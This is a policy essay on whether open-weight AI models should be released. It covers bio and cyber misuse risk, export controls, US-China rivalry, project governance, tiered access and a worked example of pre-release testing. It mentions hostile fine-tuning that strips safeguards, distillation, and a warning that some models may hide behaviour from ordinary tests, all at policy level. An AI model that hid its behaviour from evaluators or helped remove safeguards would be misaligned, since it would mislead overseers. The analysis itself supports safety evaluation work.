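Amodei replies that biology may favour attackers. A capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defences could take years to develop and distribute. A software company can send customers a fix over the internet within days, but a vaccine maker has to run trials, manufacture doses and persuade people to take them.

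The signatories could object, as Kapoor and colleagues might, that Amodei has not shown how much an open model would add to what an attacker can already get. That is a fair objection to restricting today's models, but a less persuasive one to testing the next ones, since testing is how a developer would get the evidence.

However, tests before release can settle only part of the question, though Amodei seems to hope they can settle all of it. They can show whether a model finds software flaws or explains a laboratory procedure, but the balance between attack and defence also depends on how fast software makers, hospitals and governments respond. The signatories' argument is fairly strong for hacking, provided defenders get capable models early enough, but much weaker for biological weapons.

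There is also some evidence of real attacks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is more specific than general warnings about AI-assisted attacks, though the attacker might have succeeded with other tools.

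### Concentration of power

Another argument in the letter is that relying on a few closed models would leave critical technology to a few companies, and that one company's failure could affect everyone who depends on it. An example came a month earlier, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers. A business running an open-weight model on its own computers would have had no such interruption.

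Open weights give people control over the models they already have, but much less over what developers build next. A small company can adapt Kimi K3 as it likes, but it cannot train a successor, so it depends on Moonshot or another large developer for improvements. Amodei also worries about a more extreme concentration of power, in which an authoritarian government builds the strongest models and uses them for military superiority or repression. Publishing weights would do little to prevent this, because the government could keep its best model secret.

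Critics also argue that open weights discourage investment in leading models, since developers struggle to charge for something that others give away. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that this misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends a mix of open and closed models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers. Exempting less capable models from testing, as Amodei proposes, would reduce any advantage to large companies.

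### Competition with China

The House committees argue that cheap Chinese models will make American companies dependent on China. They compare the models to Huawei network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove such equipment. A model may be harder to trace than a radio mast, because a company can download it once, modify it, rename it and build it into other products.

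The comparison is weaker for a model that somebody has already downloaded. A network operator needs its supplier for repairs and spare parts, but Moonshot cannot switch off a copy of Kimi K3 in an American data centre. Dependence is a bigger problem for companies that need each new version. The committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so future versions may cost more. They also warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect.

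Opponents of restrictions answer that limiting American open models would make this dependence worse. Just Security points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a leading model. If American developers stopped publishing weights, these users would probably turn to Chinese models, and China's progress might not slow. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese and wants the government to make safer American ones a national priority.

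This argument is persuasive against a ban on American open weights, but few people in the 2026 dispute wanted one. It does not show that American developers should skip safety tests, or settle how far Chinese companies depend on American models. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought distillation could not fully explain Kimi K3's performance, and Nathan Lambert, the former OLMo researcher, also thinks the importance of distillation is overstated.

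Later evidence suggests that distillation matters at least somewhat. According to Zhou, Anthropic reported in October that new defences had cut the amount of model reasoning outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI had missed its planned date for GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on safeguards against distillation. That is one anonymous account, and the planned model, at about three trillion parameters, would be hard to build on schedule in any case.

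### Irreversibility

Seger and colleagues' strongest reason for caution is that a government can lift a restriction later, but a developer cannot take back published weights. The letter's signatories accept that published weights cannot be recalled and that modified versions are hard to trace. They reply that closed models are not inherently safe either, since these can be stolen and can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. A long restriction can also do lasting damage if developers move abroad or users adopt foreign models.

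A simple calculation shows when it is worth delaying a release for tests. Delay is worthwhile if

p × d × H > m × B

where p is the chance that the model is dangerous, and d is the chance that tests reveal the danger and the developer then withholds the weights. H is the harm that withholding would prevent, m is the delay in months, and B is the monthly benefit of having the model available.

Suppose p is 2%, d is 50%, H is 1,000 units of harm, the delay is two months and the benefit is four units a month. The delay prevents an expected ten units of harm and forgoes eight units of benefit, so it is worthwhile.

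Developers often object that somebody else will soon publish an equally capable model. This objection favours release only if the rival's model would cause most of the same harm without providing most of the same benefit. For example, the rival's model might halve the expected harm prevented by withholding this one, to five units. If it also halved the benefit lost by waiting, to four units, waiting would still be worthwhile.

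If the developer has already decided to publish whatever the tests find, d is zero, and the delay prevents only the harm that defenders can avert by using the time to prepare.

### What the law can reach after publication

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether the government could implement a ban at all. The government could order American hosting sites such as Hugging Face to delete a model, but determined users would still find copies elsewhere.

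Companies that rent out processors may be a better target, because few people can run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on their own hardware. Truth on the Market argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act against misuse. They can recognise an unmodified copy of a banned model by comparing its files with the original. But fine-tuning changes those files, and checking what customers run would create serious privacy problems.

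The government could also forbid American companies to use a model. The Commerce Department can prohibit transactions in technology from foreign adversaries, and in 2024 it used this power to ban Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling its software to Americans. Such an order would affect businesses with assets and reputations to protect but, as Amodei points out, would do little about anonymous criminals.

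The Entity List is less useful against open weights than the threats of July suggested. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025 and still published GLM-5.3. A listing restricts what American companies can supply to a Chinese developer, but it doesn't stop Americans from downloading the developer's models.

American export law generally does not cover information that is already public. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The rule did not cover open weights. Four months later, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, clarified in May 2026 guidance that chips for companies headquartered in China had needed a licence before the rule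 and still did.

In November 2026, the bureau extended its chip controls, which can affect future models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. This closes a gap in earlier controls, which let Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips in other countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, with an exception for many American-owned companies.

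Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times. Z.AI's GLM-5.5 could be delayed until 2027 or later. These delays would give defenders more time to prepare. But the controls slow harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and they don't affect Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

### A federal review that leaves out open weights

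The federal government has its own review of models before release, but the review reportedly excludes open-weight models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which the government can get access to certain models up to 30 days before release. The White House showed leading AI companies the details on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported the exemption the next day.

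According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency based on American coverage, the review covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and developers submit them voluntarily. The government might review open-weight models later if their abilities improve sharply. This account comes from people at the meeting who spoke to reporters, and outsiders cannot check it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the administration had still not released the framework in September, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to do so.

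The exemption seems backwards, because testing before release matters most for models that developers cannot withdraw. An essay in Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else.

The exemption may add little risk at present, because American open-weight models are behind both the best closed models and the best Chinese open ones. It would matter more if American developers published the world's leading open models, as the government wants. The review does not cover Chinese developers in any case, and CAISI can usually test their models only after the weights are public. Amodei concedes that mandatory testing would need to be global to work.

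A law that required a licence to publish weights could also face a constitutional challenge. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers the source code of encryption software. But programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas training produces weights that nobody can read in the same way. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

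### China's own balance of openness and control

China's government has encouraged developers to publish their models. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House committees. Companies also have their own reasons to publish. Zixuan Li of Z.AI said in 2025 that publishing models contributes to research and helps the company win acceptance abroad.

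The Chinese government controls AI services at home much more tightly. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and those whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. These rules give the government considerable power over a chatbot in China but almost none over a copy of the model in another country.

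In July 2026 the Chinese government was reportedly considering export restrictions on AI technology, including new open-weight models. Uren thinks the government will become uncomfortable with powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove. The House committees suspect a commercial motive, with Chinese companies building a large base of foreign users and then charging them more. Both explanations could be true. Amodei sees some room for cooperation with China on preventing AI-assisted biological attacks, because they would threaten China too.

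### US policy in December 2026

In early December 2026, American companies could still use Chinese open-weight models. Zhou reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any developer on the Entity List over the distillation accusations. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had suggested that companies' own defences against distillation might reduce the need for government action. The chip rule of 19 November was the main federal action affecting Chinese developers, and it applied to both closed and open models.

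Congress was considering narrower limits on the government's use of Chinese models. Two members of the House introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October. It would bar federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, except for national security, law enforcement and security research. The ban would also cover software built on these models, so a company with federal customers might have to rebuild its product on a different model.

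A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would apply similar rules to the Defense Department and names ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It also covers models "substantially derived" from those developers' models, whether through fine-tuning or distillation, so it could reach well beyond Chinese companies. The Swiss model Apertus, for example, was partly trained on answers written by Alibaba's Qwen models, and the department would have to decide whether that made Apertus a derivative. Neither measure had become law when Zhou wrote in mid-October.

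The House committees published their joint report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation that included questioning companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash. They found that American businesses already use Chinese models widely and that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance. Their recommendations fall under five headings: building an American alternative, finding out which models are in use, sharing information about threats, penalising unlawful distillation, and setting lasting rules with allies. The headings do not include a general ban.

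Software companies are still worried about possible restrictions on open weights. Dille (2026) reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance had urged Congress to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs among the benefits. The group's chief executive, Espinel (2026), had argued in August that its members build products with both open and closed models and that their customers want to choose between them. The FIREWALL Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors could introduce it again.

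## What the projects and releases have in common and where they differ

Governments have so far left most decisions about publishing weights to developers. The table compares how the developers of seven models or model families made those decisions. "None described" means that the developer mentioned no pre-release test of dangerous abilities in its accounts.

| Model | Who decides on release | Who pays | How data is governed | Licence or terms | Tests of dangerous abilities before release | Power afterwards |
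|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience, with Hugging Face having the last word | French state, Hugging Face, volunteers' time | Fluent speakers chose many of the sources | RAIL, with 13 banned uses | None described | A licence with no clear enforcer |
| Pythia and *Deep Ignorance* | EleutherAI's staff | Companies and foundations | Public data; hazardous biology removed for *Deep Ignorance* | Open source | Hostile fine-tuning (*Deep Ignorance* only) | None over copies |
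| OLMo | Ai2, which promised its funder full openness | Allen's foundation, NSF, Nvidia | All published; sites that forbid collection left out | Open source | Refusals only | None over copies |
| Apertus | Two Swiss universities | Swiss public bodies, Swisscom | Website owners' objections applied to old text | Apache 2.0, plus a use policy | Refusals, and weapons questions by hand | Can ask users to switch to new weights |
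| Evo 2 | Arc Institute and partners | Arc Institute, with Nvidia as a partner | Viruses of complex organisms left out | Open, including data and code | Unmodified model only | None over copies |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | OpenAI | Filtered, and not published | Apache 2.0 | Maliciously fine-tuned versions | None over copies |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | Z.AI | Company's own choice | Free download of weights | Partners' hacking trials | Control of its own service only |

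The last column hardly varies because these developers could do little about a dangerous model after publishing it, however they were governed. The differences that matter for safety therefore arose before publication.

### Conditions that recur

All seven developers had obtained enough computing power to finish a model. A developer that might hold a model back also needs computers secure enough to protect the weights from thieves. That protection matters little if the weights will be public within weeks, but a great deal if they may stay private for years.

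Most of the developers also set rules for their training data before or during training, though for different reasons. BigScience, Ai2 and the Apertus team mainly wanted to respect authors, language communities or the law. EleutherAI, the Arc Institute and OpenAI removed material because of what a model might learn from it. None of the seven is a strong example of setting data rules for both reasons.

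Fewer of the projects had someone with the authority to delay a release. Only OpenAI and Z.AI are known to have held weights back while they ran more safety tests, although both had commercial reasons to publish quickly. Their models were more capable and gave them more to worry about, so these delays don't necessarily show that companies are more careful than public bodies. Several of the public and non-profit projects had also promised openness to funders or volunteers before training began, which makes a delay harder to justify. No outside body seems to have had the power to stop any of the seven releases.

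Independent testing before release was also uncommon. OpenAI let outside reviewers examine its methods, and Z.AI gave its model to partners it chose. Most outside testing of the other models began only after release.

The projects differed most in their funding for maintenance. BigScience left no organisation of its own to correct BLOOM, while Ai2 has a five-year award and the Apertus team plans to release corrected versions regularly. Maintenance cannot make up for a bad decision to publish, even when it is well funded.

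### What developers of 14 projects described

Seven cases are too few to show what is usual. For a broader study published in 2025, Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. They started from a list of 250 widely downloaded models on Hugging Face. Because the list contained no community-run projects, they added several they already knew about, including BLOOM and Pythia. Most interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes. One researcher sorted the statements in each transcript into themes, a second checked the result, and the team asked the interviewees to verify its findings.

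The researchers found five models of governance:

- **One company**, such as Meta with Llama, makes the decisions and may bring in outside experts for particular tasks.
- **One research institute**, such as Ai2, has authority over the model, but partners and donors also have influence.
- **Several research institutes** divide the work under a joint agreement. Ten German organisations did this for OpenGPT-X, a project to build a model for all 24 official EU languages.
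- **Volunteers sponsored by a non-profit** contribute to a project whose main decisions rest with a core group, as at EleutherAI.
- **Volunteers sponsored by a company** have more freedom, but the company has a large influence and sometimes the final say. BLOOM is the main example.

Even the volunteer projects were quite centralised. Between 12 and 45 Hugging Face employees worked full-time on BLOOM, and only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators. The company's chief scientific officer had the final say. An interviewee from EleutherAI thought BigScience's committees still took too much time and produced compromises instead of agreement. EleutherAI keeps control of the software that thousands of people rely on and lets volunteers lead other projects.

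Since volunteers mostly contribute after release, they have least influence when someone has to decide whether a model is safe to publish.

Linåker and colleagues heard a lot about copyright and data licensing, but report that safety considerations were otherwise "largely absent in the findings". They call this striking because open models are approaching the abilities of closed ones.

The finding has limits. The researchers had prepared questions about collaboration, motives and governance, not about safety, so some interviewees may have taken precautions they had no reason to mention. The sample also favours successful, well-known projects, and one of the four researchers works at Hugging Face, which ran or coordinated two of the projects. But people usually want to make their work look good, which should have made the interviewees more likely to bring up safety. They were also asked how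 their projects make decisions, and some would probably have mentioned safety reviews if their projects had regularly used them to decide whether to release a model.

The study recommends that governments require publicly funded projects to release their models, code and data under permissive licences. One interviewee cited Teuken-7B, the OpenGPT-X model, which took 800,000 processor-hours to train, and argued that because taxpayers had paid for those hours, the public should get something back. This is a good reason to publish by default, but if a grant makes publication an unconditional duty, nobody in the project has the authority to delay the release of a dangerous model. A funder could avoid this by requiring publication unless a named body finds that the risk is too high.

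### Can a community govern a model as a commons?

Garrido-Merchán argues that the people who build and depend on AI could govern it together as a commons, a resource that a community shares under its own rules. This would be an alternative to ownership by companies or governments.

The idea is a response to an argument by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. On a shared pasture, each herder gets the whole benefit of adding another animal, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. Hardin concluded that shared resources would be ruined unless somebody owned or policed them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom then documented fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed successfully, some for centuries. These communities limited who could use the resource and made rules about how, whereas Hardin's pasture was open to anyone.

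Copying a model doesn't leave less for everyone else, as catching a fish does. Garrido-Merchán argues that there may still be too few people to do the work that supports a model. Somebody has to document the data, pay for hosting and maintain the tests. A test that nobody maintains becomes useless as its questions end up in training data.

Garrido-Merchán also argues that a commons is fragile if it covers only one part of AI development. People who have access to a model's weights but not to its data or computing power cannot build a successor. BLOOM is the leading example of a broader commons, because it combined a public supercomputer, a jointly built model and openly measured emissions.

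Ostrom found eight principles that long-lasting commons tend to share. Most are hard to apply to weights that anyone can download:

| Principle | Can a community apply it to published weights? |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and its users | No, since anyone can obtain a copy |
| Fair rules for taking and contributing | It can ask users to contribute but cannot make them |
| A say in the rules for those affected | For the next version only |
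| Monitoring | Of how developers built the model, but not of private use |
| Penalties that grow with the offence | Very few |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Only among people who choose to take part |
| Government recognition of the right to organise | Yes |
| Local groups within larger ones | Yes |

The analogy fails mainly because published copies cannot be recalled. Garrido-Merchán counts penalties among the least developed parts of AI commons, with few options short of excluding an offender. An irrigation association can exclude a farmer who keeps taking too much water, but BigScience could not stop a fraudster who had downloaded BLOOM from using it.

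The two cases also differ in who is harmed. Overfishing hurts the people who fish, so they have a reason to watch one another. Using a model to attack a hospital doesn't damage other users' copies, and the hospital's patients have no vote in the community that published the model.

Commons theory therefore supports publishing weights less than it first appears to. Publication removes the limits on who can use a model, and so turns a governed commons into something closer to Hardin's open pasture. Garrido-Merchán accepts that a commons may exclude outsiders, for example when an Indigenous people restricts the use of data about itself. A consortium could likewise jointly govern its computing time, its hazardous data and any unpublished weights, sharing them among its members for years without giving them to everyone.

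### Tiered release

Under tiered release, the more dangerous a model is, the fewer people can obtain its weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, proposed this as a general policy for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. It would work roughly as follows:

- Most models would remain available to everyone.
- If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. UK Biobank, which holds health data on volunteers, already vets researchers in a similar way.
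- Other researchers could use such a model in a sandbox, a controlled system that does not give them the weights.
- A model that nobody could release safely would stay closed.

Under the Centre for Future Generations' proposal, government AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. The Centre gives the safety case as an example of the evidence needed. This is a document that makes precise claims about a model's safety and supports them with evidence and argument. Concordia AI and Z.AI's coloured zones follow a similar logic but give public institutes a smaller role.

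The verified-download tier looks the weakest, because each approved researcher would have a complete copy and a single leak would have the same effect as publishing the weights. A sandbox is safer, but it would be little use for research on safeguards unless its operator allowed fine-tuning and inspection of the model's internals.

One objection is cost, because someone must check applicants, run the sandbox and watch for misuse for as long as the model is in use, whereas a developer can put weights on Hugging Face almost for free. The Centre concedes that this needs continuing investment and expects developers to provide it. A company could pay from its revenue, but a university project would need someone to fund the access arrangements after the research grant ends.

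Another objection is that gatekeepers may shut out people who pose no danger. A developer at the Chinese company Ant Group told Linåker and colleagues that they could not apply for a Llama licence because their identity documents placed them in mainland China. A tiered system could exclude many more people in this way. The Centre accepts that some models might remain unavailable to most of the world, and thinks this could still be the safest option, especially if governments and technical experts from many countries agreed on it. An appeals process and published reasons for refusals would make such a system fairer, but slower and more expensive.

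The hardest problem is deciding who should judge. Safety institutes have different priorities, and experts may describe the same danger differently. The Centre compares two reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from the research organisation RAND. Both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat without expert help. But the Academies focused on specialised design tools and briefly mentioned general models as a possible future concern, while RAND warned that general models were rapidly approaching expert level. A threshold based on one report could differ a good deal from one based on the other.

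Better tests would settle only part of this. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) reported the conclusions of 18 experts with a wide range of views, brought together by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The experts agreed that some future models would justify "precautionary friction", such as staged release or structured access. They also agreed that decisions about release are value judgements, because decision-makers have incomplete information and differ in how much risk they will tolerate. Whoever decides should at least be consistent and explain their reasons.

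It would make sense for independent testers to measure what a model does after hostile fine-tuning, but a body that answers to the public should decide how much risk is acceptable and publish that limit before it sees the results. This system would not bind developers in countries that have not adopted it.

### Plans for larger public projects

Public bodies are planning bigger collaborations. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium co-funded by the European Union, aims to build "truly open" models that comply with EU rules and cover Europe's languages. It announced its first official model, Prelude 9B, on 2 December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026).

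According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the consortium trained the model on about 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages, using 1,024 processors of Italy's Leonardo supercomputer. It published the weights, intermediate checkpoints, code and training logs under the Apache 2.0 licence. It has also released the data for the main part of training and is preparing the rest.

Prelude is a base model with no safety training, so it does not refuse any request. In effect, the consortium publishes everything and leaves precautions to whoever adapts the model. It warns people not to use Prelude as a chatbot without adding safety measures, and plans to release a post-trained version within weeks. Its announcement describes tests of languages and general ability, but no tests for dangerous abilities.

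This is reasonable for a model of Prelude's size, since much more capable models are already public. By the method used for Apertus, its training took an estimated 5.5 × 10²³ operations, roughly a twentieth of the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. This approach would be hard to defend for a model nearly as capable as the best ones.

Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that European countries have agreed to set up a European Future AI Lab with private partners. It will have more than €1 billion in initial funding and should start work in the second quarter of 2027. The funding is several times the OMAI award and could plausibly pay for a leading model. Companies might prefer to keep a strong model private, while public funders might expect it to be published. The partners would do well to settle in the founding agreement who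 can delay a release, before anyone has a particular model to defend.

### An example: a public model that is strong in biology

Suppose a consortium of 12 universities has used a public grant to build a 200-billion-parameter model that is very good at biology. It could publish the full model, publish a filtered version, or keep the weights private and offer structured access.

The consortium spent another $6 million training a second model from scratch on data without hazardous virology. If it had decided to filter the data before the first run, it could have saved most of that money, but it would have had no unfiltered model for virologists.

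Before testing, the consortium adopted two rules. It will not publish any model that scores 60 or more out of 100 on a test of help with biological weapons, or any that scores over five points higher than the best open-weight model already available. Independent testers then fine-tune all three models as a capable attacker would:

| Model | Dangerous ability before fine-tuning | Dangerous ability after hostile fine-tuning | Ordinary biology |
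|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 35 | 68 | 84 |
| Filtered model | 20 | 51 | 81 |
| Best existing open-weight model | 31 | 48 | 75 |

Before fine-tuning, the complete model looks only slightly more dangerous than one people can already download, but after fine-tuning it breaks both rules, so the consortium cannot publish it. The filtered model meets both rules and is nearly as good as the complete one at ordinary biology. The consortium should publish the filtered model and give vetted virologists structured access to the complete one.

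Different results would lead to different choices:

- If the complete model had scored 52 after fine-tuning, the consortium could have published it in full and would have had no need for the filtered version.
- If the filtered model had scored 64, filtering would not have been enough, and both models should have stayed under structured access.
- If filtering had cut the score for ordinary biology to 60, publishing the filtered model would have been safe but of little use, because biologists could already download a better one.
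- If the best existing open-weight model had also scored 68, publishing the complete model would have added little risk but still broken the absolute limit. Because this consortium requires a model to pass both rules, it would have withheld the model.

The filtered model is nine points below the absolute limit but only two below the limit on marginal risk. If scores vary by three or four points between runs, the testers need to repeat the test before anyone relies on the two-point margin. They should also tell the consortium what data and how much computing power they used, since an attacker with more of either might do better.

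Structured access also has to be affordable. Two servers with eight processors each would cost about $420,000 a year at $3 per processor-hour. Four people to vet applicants and monitor use might cost another $600,000, for a total of about $1 million a year. That budget could cover a few hundred virologists, but four people could not properly check 20,000 biologists. If most biologists needed the complete model, the consortium would need much more money or have to accept long waits.

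The terms of the grant could still prevent this outcome. If they required the consortium to publish all its data, it would have to release the virology documents it had filtered out, and an attacker would need those documents to undo the filtering. The consortium should negotiate an exception for such data before it accepts the money, and set a date to test the models again. If defences against biological attacks improve enough to justify a higher limit, it can publish the complete model then.
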